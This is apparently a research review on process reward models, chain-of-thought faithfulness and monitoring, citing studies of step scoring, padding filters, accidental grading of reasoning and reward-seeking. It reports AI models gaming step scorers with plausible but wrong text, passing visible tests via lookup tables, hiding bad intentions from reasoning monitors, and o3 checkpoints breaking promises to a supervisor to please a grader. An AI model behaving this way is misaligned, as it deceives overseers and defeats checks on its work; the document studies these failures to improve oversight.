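The left side is the information that the written checks, *Z*, contain about the true step labels, *Y*, beyond what the model could tell at first reading, *R*. The first term on the right is the model's uncertainty at first reading about whether the answer was right, *D*. The second term is subtracted to account for the model's remaining errors, which occur at rate *P*ₑ. The third, also subtracted, is the uncertainty about *D* that would remain even if the step labels were known. If the model starts with an even chance (1 bit of uncertainty) and ends with a 10% error rate (0.47 bits), and the third term is 0.1 bits, the checks must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps.

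The inequality is a weaker guarantee than it appears, because it doesn't show that the model identifies which step is wrong. Even a check consisting only of "this answer is wrong" would contain information about the steps, since at least one of them must be wrong. Fan and colleagues saw this failure in an older Qwen model, which kept getting better at judging answers while its ability to locate errors peaked and then declined.

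Getting better at finding errors also did little to help the 4-billion-parameter model choose correct solutions. On a best-of-eight test, it chose a correct answer 72.8% of the time before training and 73.3% after.

### How models exploit step scorers

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a process reward model is itself a learned judge, so it brings back a weakness that developers had removed by checking final answers with a program. A model in training can find writing habits that the judge scores highly.

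In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model using the product of its step scores as the only reward. The model solved 31% of GSM8K problems, compared with 71% for the same model trained on right answers. On a set of hard problems, its step scores rose quickly while the number of right answers hardly changed. Its solutions had numbered steps and plausible reasoning, but were verbose and contained basic errors.

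A second process reward model confirmed that the high scores were undeserved. It gave the exploiting model's solutions an average score of 0.03, compared with 0.51 from the process reward model used in training.

In VeriGate, Agrawal and colleagues therefore use the process reward model's step scores only when all of the model's attempts at a problem are wrong, because checking the answers then gives it nothing to learn from. Their basic training method has the model attempt each problem several times and rewards each attempt according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. If every attempt is wrong, the scores are all the same and no attempt is reinforced. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem will fail all of eight attempts about 66% of the time.

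VeriGate credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The steps of solution B above would get 1.75, 0.80 and 0.60. It then compares each figure with the average for all the attempts at that problem.

Across six tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved an average of 3.0 percentage points more problems when trained with VeriGate than when trained on answers alone. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain was 1.6 points. About 70% of the smaller model's gain came from a single test. On the hard problems, solutions produced after VeriGate training scored 0.20 with the training scorer and 0.14 with the second scorer, so they seem to have improved in ways that raised both scores. But only 1.6% of the answers to these problems were right, about the same as for the exploiting model.

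Agrawal and colleagues prove that their method is unaffected by any trick that raises all the summed scores for a problem by the same amount. But a phrase that added 0.1 to every step's own score could still affect training, because it would add 0.3 to the sum for the first of three steps and 0.1 to the sum for the last.

Accurate labels don't prevent exploitation either. Gadetsky and colleagues trained one scorer on Lightman's human labels and another on the same solutions without labels. In place of labels, they used the probabilities that a language model assigned to "correct" and "incorrect" marks after each step, judging several solutions together. When they used the human-labelled scorer to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the training collapsed in fewer than 50 rounds. With the unlabelled scorer, the same model trained to the end without collapsing, though a different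 7-billion-parameter model eventually exploited both scorers. They have not fully explained why the unlabelled scorer was more robust.

### Two methods named FaithRL

Two methods published in 2026, both named FaithRL, reward "faithful" steps. Neither measures whether the text matches the computation that produced the answer.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) covers questions about a passage of text and calls a sentence of reasoning faithful if the passage supports it. A separate model checks each sentence. If the final answer is wrong, every sentence gets a penalty. If it is right, faithful sentences get a reward and unfaithful ones get a penalty. When a sentence fails the check, the model being trained also rewrites its reasoning from that point, so that training can compare the two versions.

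Rewarding correct steps reduced the share of unsupported sentences in the reasoning behind right answers from 21.0% to 7.5% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model answering questions about news articles. Rewarding only the answers had made the reasoning less well supported as training went on, even as the answers became better supported.

The model also learned to exploit the step rewards by writing true sentences that added nothing, much as a child might pad out a page of working with correct but useless sums. Nie and colleagues responded by adding a penalty for repeatedly returning to the same point.

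*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for questions that require several facts. Each step must rest on the evidence needed for the answer, so a true but irrelevant statement does not count. The method credits only the supported steps in solutions that do better than average and penalizes only the unsupported steps in those that do worse, so supported early steps aren't penalized for later mistakes.

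Over training, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Compared with a model trained on answers alone, it gave about as many right answers (82.4% against 82.8%) and about half as many false ones (7.3% against 14.4%), because it more often declined to answer. This is an improvement for anyone who relies on the answers. But a model that already knew the answer could write a well-supported argument for it afterwards and earn the same credit. Gui and colleagues describe the evidence in a solution as the knowledge "used", but their checker can assess only what the model wrote.

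### Correct steps and steps the model used

Every scorer in this section has this limitation because it calculates its score only from the question and the written text. Suppose two models both write "3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 8 = 28, 28 ÷ 4 = 7". One used the 28 to calculate the 7, while the other had already arrived at 7 and wrote the lines because such lines usually come before an answer. The product of the step scores is 0.77 for both, and a perfect scorer would give both 1. More labels or better error-finding wouldn't help a scorer tell them apart, because their text is identical.

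Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that a model's written steps do not necessarily represent its internal reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study of openly available reasoning models, in which 30% to 60% of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answers to mathematics questions. Some of those steps may have repeated or checked others, so the figure doesn't show that the models ignored their working. A process reward model would still give full credit to a correct step that had little effect on the answer.

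Step rewards may also remove a useful warning sign. When a model writes a wrong step and still reaches the right answer, it may not have relied on that step. In Uesato's experiment, 19.8% of right answers from the model trained only on answers included a wrong step, compared with about 4% from the model trained on step scores. The lower figure could mean that the second model calculated more soundly, or only that it wrote more tidily.

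### When correcting the steps corrects the calculation

The case for step rewards is strongest when the answer depends on what the model has written. If a model writes "36 − 8 = 26" and then uses the written 26 when it divides by 4, it will get the wrong answer. Training it to write 28 corrects the calculation as well as the text. The score still measures only whether the step is correct, but here the model uses that step to get its answer.

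The Dutch studies of division suggest when this is likely. Pupils who had been calculating hard problems mentally became more accurate when they had to write, perhaps because writing helped them keep track of intermediate results. A child who remembers that 8 + 5 is 13 has no intermediate results to track, so giving marks for "8 + 2 + 3" would probably only get the child to write it down.

By analogy, step rewards should change how a model calculates mainly on problems that it can't solve without written working. Developers can identify these problems by having the model answer with and without working. They can also change a number in the working and see whether the answer changes. Dalton's experiments on written addition suggest that working can help only a little, since just one of three checkpoints did significantly better with it.

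Nie and colleagues reward steps only when the answer is right, including on every problem the model could have solved without step rewards. VeriGate uses step scores only when every attempt has failed, so tidy working earns no extra reward when the model already gets the answer right. But this means VeriGate uses the scores on hard problems, where scorers are least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that step scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH problems but much less well on harder sets, where many correct solutions got low scores.

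## Rewarding or penalizing the reasoning text itself

A process reward model can't detect whether a model used the steps it wrote, so some researchers have tried to train for other properties of the reasoning text, such as whether the answer depends on it. Two AI companies have also graded reasoning text by accident while trying to avoid it.

### Testing whether later steps affect the answer

Suppose a model solves the pencil problem from the last section. It works out that each child gets 7, then writes "Wait, let me check that" and repeats the calculation. A reader might think the model could still have changed its answer.

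Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested whether such sentences matter. They cut a model's reasoning off after each sentence, made it answer immediately, and recorded how probable the model considered that answer. The probabilities below are invented:

| Last line before the cut | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 9 | 0.20 |
| 3 × 12 = 36 | 9 | 0.30 |
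| 36 − 8 = 28 | 7 | 0.90 |
| 28 ÷ 4 = 7 | 7 | 0.96 |
| The second calculation | 7 | 0.96 |

The probability rises most, by 0.60, when the model writes "36 − 8 = 28". Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. They call the reasoning after it epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer.

They ran this test on three openly available models with questions in mathematics, logic and science. When gpt-oss-20b solved competition problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so one sentence usually settled the answer. The boundary came after 43% to 68% of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning text, but often after only 13% to 23% of the text from a Gemma model.

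Cutting the text shows that the model can reach its answer without the later sentences, but those sentences might still be able to change the answer. Scalena and colleagues therefore also altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning by 1 to 5. In one condition, they gave the model only the text up to the boundary, with errors in it. In the other, they gave it the whole text, with errors only after the boundary.

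| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, errors up to the boundary | Answer unchanged, errors after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The answer depends more on the earlier numbers. But the comparison isn't quite even, because when errors appeared only after the boundary, the model still had all the original working before it. Altering half of the later numbers also changed 28% of the answers, so the later text does affect the answer. A check can still overturn the answer if it disagrees with it, even though it may change nothing when it agrees.

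These results apply only to problems where reasoning helps, because Scalena and colleagues left out those that a model could answer correctly without it. They also note that a model made to answer early may give an answer it would have changed had it continued reasoning.

### Withholding reward from padded reasoning

In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) used a similar test to train models. They found the first step at which a model would answer correctly if made to stop there, and labelled every later step as padding. If a model needs only the first four of its ten steps, the other six are padding. Dividing those six by the nine steps after the first gives a score of 0.67. A model that gets the problem wrong and then corrects itself isn't penalized for the correction, because it would not have answered correctly before then.

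Running this test at every training step would be slow, so they trained a probe to recognize padding from a model's internal activity. A frozen copy of the original model reads each attempt, and the probe scores the copy's activity. The model in training can therefore lower its score only by writing different text. If the average score is too high, the attempt gets no reward, even if the answer is right.

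The training compares each attempt with the average for its group of eight, as VeriGate does. Suppose four attempts are right and two of those are padded. Without the filter, each right attempt would get +1 and each wrong one −1. With it, the two right attempts without padding each get +1.73, the wrong ones −0.58 and the padded ones 0. The filter therefore makes training push the model harder towards the right attempts without padding, but doesn't push it directly away from the padded ones.

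The table compares models trained with and without the filter. For tool use, the padding figure is the average share of planning passages that the probe marked as padded. For the other tasks, it is the share of solutions.

| Task | Padding, ordinary training | Padding, with filter | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
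| Programming | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| Tool use | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| General knowledge | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

Parekh and Goyal describe these as reductions of 11% to 100%, but the 100% is a drop from three padded solutions in 500 to none. Programming is the only task with a large, clear change.

The filter's effect on programming accuracy is uncertain. At the end of training, the model trained with the filter solved about 24 of 131 problems, compared with 28 for the model trained without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Parekh and Goyal emphasize each model's best score during training, which was 37% with the filter and 30% without it. After ordinary training, the most padded third of solutions were correct about 33% of the time, compared with 9% for the least padded third. The filter would therefore have withheld reward from many correct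 solutions.

Using the same probe to train a model and to measure the result could exaggerate the benefit. Parekh and Goyal therefore had GPT-4.1 judge 100 programming solutions from each model without seeing the probe's scores. It rated 73% of the filtered model's solutions as faithful, compared with 49% of the ordinarily trained model's. A second AI judge found the ordinarily trained model's solution more padded in 57% of programming pairs, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. The filter probably reduces padding, but perhaps by less than the probe indicates.

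Simply penalizing length did not work. It produced the shortest programming solutions but raised the share with padding to 37.4%.

Even a perfect padding filter would pass a model that already had the answer and wrote one line of working for show. Parekh and Goyal acknowledge that their test doesn't show whether the visible steps caused the answer.

### Rewarding answers that depend on the text

A developer could instead reward the model when its answer depends on what it wrote. Mendi and Bent (2026) tried this in *Why2Speak* with an assistant that follows a group conversation and must decide at each point whether to speak. Speaking was the right choice about 13% of the time.

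The experiment used Qwen3-8B, which can make decisions with or without writing its reasoning first. Without reasoning, it spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, it did so at 23.2%, but it missed 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 2.6%. This is strong reactivity, since asking for reasoning greatly changed the model's decisions.

During training, a wrong decision earned 0 and a correct one earned 1, or 1.3 if cutting the reasoning off partway would have changed it. The bonus brought no measurable improvement. On a 0-to-1 measure of decision quality, the original model scored 0.536, a model rewarded only for correct decisions scored 0.520, and two versions trained with the bonus scored 0.549 and 0.500. Repeated training runs with the same reward differed by at least as much as these scores did.

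Nor did the models come to depend more on what they had written. To measure this, Mendi and Bent first removed the second half of the original model's reasoning, which changed 27.7% of its decisions. They then replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length, which changed 40.3%. The gap of 12.6 percentage points estimates how much the content of the first half matters. They trained three models with each reward and measured the same gap:

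| Reward | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 |
| Correct decisions plus the bonus | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 |

All three models trained with the bonus had a smaller gap than the original model. Their average was higher than that of the models trained without it, but the results varied too much for three runs to establish a difference.

Mendi and Bent suggest that a model could earn the bonus if its decision depended on whether a reasoning passage was present but not on what the passage said. When they disrupted the reasoning, the model almost always went back to speaking. So if it had correctly stayed silent after a full passage, cutting the passage could change its decision regardless of the content.

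They did not test this explanation directly, but other evidence makes it plausible that having some text can matter apart from its content. Anthropic believes that its model Claude Mythos Preview benefits slightly from filler such as "1 2 3" in place of reasoning, apparently because processing the extra text lets it do more computation.

The bonus may also have failed because training changed the model too little. In about 15 of every 16 groups, all of the model's attempts earned the same reward, so the model could learn nothing from those groups. A longer run with more varied attempts fixed most of this problem but didn't improve the decisions. Mendi and Bent report only decision quality for that run, so we can't tell whether stronger training would have made the model depend more on its text.

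A better-designed bonus would reward the model only if half of its own reasoning preserved the decision and filler of the same length did not. Mendi and Bent recommend this kind of control for future rewards.

### Making the answer pass through the text

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) keep the rewards the same but change how the model learns from them. They want information from the question to reach the answer only through the reasoning text.

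They set three conditions for faithful reasoning. The text must be sufficient, meaning someone who read only the text could predict the answer. It must be complete, meaning the question adds almost no information about the answer once the text is known. In symbols, with *P* for the question, *C* for the reasoning text and *A* for the answer, H(*A* | *C*) should be low and I(*P*; *A* | *C*) close to zero. The text must also be necessary, meaning changing it would change the answer.

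A child who remembers that 8 + 5 is 13 and then writes "8 + 2 = 10, 10 + 3 = 13" meets the first two conditions but not the third. Anyone could predict 13 from the written steps, but the child would have given that answer without them.

Jia and colleagues tested four ways of discouraging the shortcut. All four apply only when training updates the model, so the model still has the question as input when it answers.

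| Method | What changes during the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Update mask | The answer can't draw directly on the question |
| Gradient mask | The answer can draw on the question, but training doesn't strengthen that connection |
| CoT Gradient | Only the reasoning text directly shapes the adjustment |
| FACT | A small disturbance makes the model's internal representation of the question less reliable |

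In the first experiment, a small Gemma model solved arithmetic problems that came with a hint, such as a number that "a Stanford professor guessed". The hint was right 75% of the time. After ordinary training, the model got about 75% of answers right, followed wrong hints more often and rarely mentioned them. All four methods increased how often the hinted number appeared in the reasoning.

That measure is generous, because a model that works out the answer itself will also write the hinted number whenever the hint is right. Jia and colleagues therefore changed the hint, either in the question or in the reasoning text, and measured how much each change affected the answer probabilities. They subtracted the question's effect from the text's effect and divided by the sum of the two. If changing the text had an effect of 3 and changing the question had an effect of 1, the score would be (3 −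 1) ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.5.

With ordinary training, the score grew more negative, meaning the answer depended more and more on the hint in the question. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the score stayed near or above zero. FACT helped less consistently. CoT Gradient also gave much higher accuracy when the hint was wrong, so in this case training seems to have changed how the model solved the problems as well as what it wrote.

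In the second experiment, larger Gemma models had to repair faulty programs and earned rewards for passing visible tests. With every training method, the models learned to cheat by writing a lookup table, a list of the test inputs with the expected outputs. The 4-billion-parameter model passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Its reasoning almost never showed the table after ordinary training or training with the gradient mask, but showed it much more often after training with the other three methods.

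In the third experiment, Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. Models trained normally and with CoT Gradient followed the hints about equally often and were equally accurate without them. But as normal training went on, the model's reasoning revealed its use of hints less and less. With CoT Gradient, the share of hint-following answers whose reasoning at least implicitly reflected the hint rose to about 90%.

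These methods may help someone monitor a model by reading its reasoning, but they are less reliable for stopping cheating. The largest model Jia and colleagues trained had 12 billion parameters, and the two masks required too much compute to use in the Qwen experiment.

### Reasoning text that companies graded by accident

Researchers have found that penalizing bad intentions in a model's reasoning text can stop the model from mentioning them without stopping all of the bad behaviour. A comment on *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* notes that OpenAI recommends against training models to write reasoning that sounds nice. In a December 2025 clarification about Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) said it was continuing its practice of not training on the chain of thought.

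Both companies later found that they had graded some of their models' reasoning. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the programs that calculate rewards in about 8% of training episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic gives the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview, but Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* gives it for all three models.

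Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it may plausibly have affected the model's ability to reason without showing it or to keep secrets. In one encouraging test, the model solved mathematics problems just as well when Anthropic replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so at least in mathematics it was not relying on a hidden code in its exact wording. But the test doesn't show whether the model had stopped mentioning things it used to mention.

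*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes two earlier cases of this error at Anthropic. In one, graders could see the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training. In the other, graders could see Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

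Redwood Research argues that checking 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of examples were faulty, the chance that none of the 100 would be faulty is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have about a 1% chance of catching an error that affected 0.01% of examples. Redwood Research also suggests changing the reasoning in a sample of attempts, while keeping everything else the same, to see whether the reward changes. This applies to the grader the same kind of test used to check whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning text.

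The problem continued in later models. In an August 2026 report, summarized by the investment platform Webull, Anthropic estimated that reasoning text had leaked into the reward calculation in at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic aims to bring this below 0.1% with new controls.

Some of the language models OpenAI used to grade attempts during training could see the reasoning text. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts. OpenAI found the problem after building a system to detect it automatically, and concluded that the grading was unlikely to have done much damage.

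### Why finding no harm is only moderate evidence

OpenAI gave Redwood Research an early draft of its findings to review. The reviewer mostly agreed with them and estimated that OpenAI's investigation had removed about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused.

OpenAI's main evidence was that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that a general measure of how well people or programs can monitor the model through its reasoning stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure. It did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, so it lacked a comparison for that model like the silent group in an experiment on thinking aloud.

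This evidence rules out a large effect on the graders, but a small one could still matter. The reviewer thinks graders who can't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their instructions differ slightly, so a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning could easily go unnoticed. The reviewer guesses that the whole training run used ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words). If so, 1% of the affected 1.5% would still be 1.5 billion tokens.

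The general measure could also miss a rare but important change. Suppose that GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and received lower scores for doing so. Those mentions would appear in only 15 of every million attempts overall. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning, and the general measure would stay the same. The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the grading suppressed something this concerning.

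OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning text. In all but one, the grading affected more attempts than it had in any released model, and the properties OpenAI studied, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. The reviewer finds this convincing for those properties, but a model might learn to leave out a rare admission much faster than it learns to sound confident.

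Some of OpenAI's reassurances rest on evidence it did not publish. The reviewer also thinks avoiding this error would not be enough to keep reasoning text informative. Companies train new models partly on the outputs of older ones, which may pass on any habit of leaving things out. Rewards for a model's visible answers can also affect how it writes its reasoning.

### When the account changes and the behaviour does not

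Frampton and Faulkenberry's students reported calculating more often without a matching change in their response times. Response times are less useful for models, because a model that writes more takes longer whether or not it uses what it writes. Researchers can instead check whether the model still follows a hint, or whether changing its text changes its answer. By the first measure, the Qwen model trained with CoT Gradient resembled the students. It followed wrong hints about as often as the model with ordinary training, but its reasoning reflected them more often.

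In this case the account became more accurate, but it becomes less accurate when a penalty removes mention of bad intentions and leaves some of the behaviour. A change in reports without a change in behaviour therefore doesn't show whether the reports have improved. Jia and colleagues could tell because they had planted the hint and knew when the model followed it, whereas Kirk and Ashcraft didn't know how each adult solved each sum.

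A reward can also make an account look better without making it more faithful. In Mendi and Bent's experiment, the original model's stated reason for speaking matched the conversation's assigned category in 37.8% of cases. This rose to 42.5% after training on correct decisions and 47.4% with the bonus. But two people who sorted the stated reasons into these categories agreed only 38.3% of the time, so the increase may mean little. Even a real increase would show only that the model named a suitable reason more often, not that the reason had affected its decision.

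Rewarding correct steps can still improve a calculation that depends on them. If Scalena and colleagues are right about the commitment boundary, most of those steps come before it, and rewarding a more careful-sounding check after it might change only the wording.

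## Detecting a change of strategy during training

Comparing a model before and after training can show that its answers or explanations changed, but not which changed first. Siegler and Stern could tell which changed first in children because they timed and questioned the same second graders for eight weeks and classified every trial. Researchers can do something similar with a model by testing its checkpoints. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a young field that tracks how a model's internal mechanisms form during training.

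Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, are easier to study than children in some ways. A child may learn from every problem an experimenter sets, but testing doesn't change a checkpoint, so researchers can give every checkpoint the same problems. If they notice a change between two checkpoints, they can go back and test any saved in between.

### A model that could choose before it could explain

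Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that a language model showed a delay like the one in the inversion experiment. They invented preferences for 100 characters and trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for them. For example, it might choose a washing machine for Gregor Samsa, who cares about noise, price and three other attributes. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, and the right choice was the option with the higher weighted score.

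Suppose Gregor's weights are −100 for noise and 50 for capacity, and the machines are otherwise identical. Machine A is 20% of the way up the noise range and 40% of the way up the capacity range, so it scores (−100 × 0.2) + (50 × 0.4) = 0. Machine B is at 50% and 80%, so it scores −50 + 40 = −10. A is the right choice because its score is higher. The training data included the options and the right choice but never the weights.

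The researchers then estimated the weights behind the model's choices from 16 decisions per character. In separate conversations, they asked the model to state how heavily it had weighted each attribute, and averaged 24 of these reports. The table shows the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

| | Checkpoint 1000 | Checkpoint 3000 |
|---|---|---|
| Match between choices and target weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
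| Match between reports and choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

By checkpoint 1000, the model chose well but described its choices poorly. After that, its reports improved a lot while its choices improved only a little, although nobody had trained it to report anything. It can't have succeeded by describing what a sensible person would want, because the preference weights were random. Claude 3.5 Haiku could have taken its account of carrying the 1 from textbook explanations, but this model had no such text to draw on because Gregor's preferences were invented.

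The delay may not be common. Atkinson and colleagues tried 15 combinations of training settings and picked the one with the best average of the two measures, so the experiment shows only that the delay can happen. Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters eventually chose about as well as the largest one, but their reports did not become accurate. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models even tended to contradict their choices. In a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, either choices and reports improved together or the reports stayed poor.

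The delay also depended on whether the model could reason before responding. When the 32-billion-parameter model could write out its reasoning first, its reports matched its choices fairly well throughout training. The model may have been able to work out its preferences in writing before it could state them directly. But in this test it could also reason before making its choices, so the reasoning may have shaped both the choices and the reports.

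### Where the model kept its preferences

Atkinson and colleagues trained only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to each of the model's 64 layers. To find out which layers mattered, they removed the adapter from more and more layers and noted when the model's choices and reports stopped matching the target weights. At checkpoint 3000, this happened five or six layers earlier in the network than at checkpoint 1000. Training seems to have moved the model's preferences to earlier layers, where its existing ability to put things into words could perhaps use them.

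A second experiment tested this idea by controlling where a model could store what it learned. The 14-billion-parameter model has 40 layers, and its reports were poor when the researchers trained all of them. Its reports were much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only later layers did not help, so the improvement did not come simply from training fewer layers.

The children's solution times stayed the same when they began to report the shortcut, which suggests that they had kept the same strategy and only their reports had changed. The model's reports, by contrast, may have improved because it had started to make its choices differently.

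### Checking a report without reading it

If a model's report comes from the process that produced its choice, the same parts of the model should matter for both. Atkinson and colleagues tested this by training 32 pairs of new adapters. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one started from checkpoint 1000 and the other from checkpoint 3000. They kept only pairs in which both adapters chose well and only the one started from checkpoint 3000 reported accurately.

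They gradually switched on each adapter and estimated how much each part contributed to the choices and to the reports. They then measured how similar the two patterns were, where 1 means the same parts mattered in the same proportions and 0 means the patterns were unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. For the accurate reporters, layer 38 mattered most for both tasks. For the others, layer 38 mattered most for reports and layer 49 for choices.

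The researchers confirmed the result by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and testing the adapter on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

The test is better at comparing groups than at judging a single adapter, because the scores varied widely. If the scores were normally distributed, a random accurate reporter would outscore a random inaccurate one about 82% of the time. Also, all the accurate reporters started from one checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones from the other, so something else that changed between the checkpoints could have affected the scores. A comparison of 100 characters within checkpoint 1000 avoids this problem, but there the correlation between similarity and accurate reporting was only 0.20.

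### Explanations that follow a change in behaviour

A monitor that relies on a model's explanations needs them to stay up to date as training changes the model. In *Introspective Coupling*, the models' explanations did so even though the training examples still described the models' original behaviour. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to predict how its response would change if researchers removed part of the input, such as a hint. A separate penalty discouraged the model from changing its behaviour, but some of its answers changed anyway.

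In the most informative cases, the old and new behaviour needed different explanations. The model's explanation fitted its new behaviour in 79% of these cases for multiple-choice questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit stories and 63% for decisions on whether to refuse a request. Without the penalty, the model's behaviour changed more, and its explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

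The researchers suspected that explanations keep up with changes in a model's behaviour only if most of the training examples still describe it correctly, so they rewrote the examples throughout training to keep a fixed share matched to its current behaviour. Explanations kept up when the share was 70% or more, but not when it was 60% or less. This can't be a general threshold, because explanations from a Llama model also worked, though they agreed with Qwen's own on only 53% of examples. Random errors may do more harm than consistent differences between models. The researchers acknowledge their account is incomplete.

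The result is encouraging for monitoring because developers may not need to write new explanations after every change. Explanations also kept up when the researchers added other training data, including ordinary conversations with users. But explanations are most likely to fall behind when a developer wants to change a model's behaviour substantially, because the developer then can't penalize every change.

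### Reasoning text that grows and then shrinks

Changes in the length of a model's reasoning might also indicate a change of strategy. Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, trained several models on programming, mathematics and commonsense questions by rewarding right answers. The reasoning grew longer as accuracy rose, stopped growing when accuracy peaked, and then got shorter while accuracy stayed about the same. After training, the models did about as well without the reasoning as with it.

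Singh and colleagues compare this to a person who first needs conscious effort to do a task and later does it automatically. It also resembles Ericsson and Simon's view that, with practice, intermediate results stop passing through working memory.

The evidence is weaker than the comparison suggests. The main curve pools different models and tasks, so it can't show when any one model changed strategy. Singh and colleagues say the same curve appeared across models and tasks, but their paper is inconsistent about which models they used. Its description of the experiment lists a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, while the results refer to one with 23 billion.

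The measures also describe the text more than the process that produced it. Singh and colleagues counted reasoning as correct only if it contained no false statements and skipped no steps. The share of correct reasoning fell as accuracy rose, but a model that wrote less would fail this test more often even if everything it wrote was true. They acknowledge that length and correctness are surface measures and that shorter text doesn't guarantee a model has internalized a task.

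Removing the reasoning is a better test, though the text of the paper gives no accuracy figures for it. A model that does equally well without its reasoning can answer without writing. It may still use the reasoning when it does write, just as a pupil who can divide mentally may rely on paper when it is available. Singh and colleagues also found that performance on tasks outside the training fell as the reasoning got shorter, so whatever the models had internalized may have been narrow.

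### Earlier work on small arithmetic models

Atkinson and colleagues compare their result to grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022. In grokking, a small model learns its training examples, often by memorizing them, and only much later starts to solve new problems of the same kind. Qwen3-32B differed in that it learned one task and later became able to do another.

In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) studied how written steps and recall develop together. They trained a model with 86 million parameters on an Indonesian method that calculates from left to right. While the model still got few answers right, blocking a relevant earlier step hurt its predictions more than blocking an irrelevant one. It was following the procedure but getting many of the small sums within it wrong. As accuracy rose from under 10% to about 60%, probes became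 better at reading the correct digit from the model's internal activity just before the model wrote it.

Lumbantobing and Situngkir conclude that the model had begun to recall small sums, as people do in mental arithmetic. But the probes would also improve if the model had instead become better at calculating them.

### Problems that separate two strategies

To detect a change of strategy, researchers need problems on which the old and new strategies give different results. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) faced this difficulty in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* when they tested whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it thinks will earn a reward. The two aims lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what people want.

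Højmark and colleagues therefore put the two aims in conflict. They trained two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool they needed to complete a programming task.

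The checkpoints came from a single training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The average of the two conditions rises only from 32% to 48%, which would make the model look somewhat less honest. But the difference between the conditions shows that the model's honesty had come to depend much more on what it believed the grader wanted.

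The researchers also tested harmless choices of programming style at four checkpoints. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, but the increase was clear on some sets and doubtful on others. Results changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership. This suggests that the increase wasn't just a result of later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, which should have made the model more responsive in those conflicts too.

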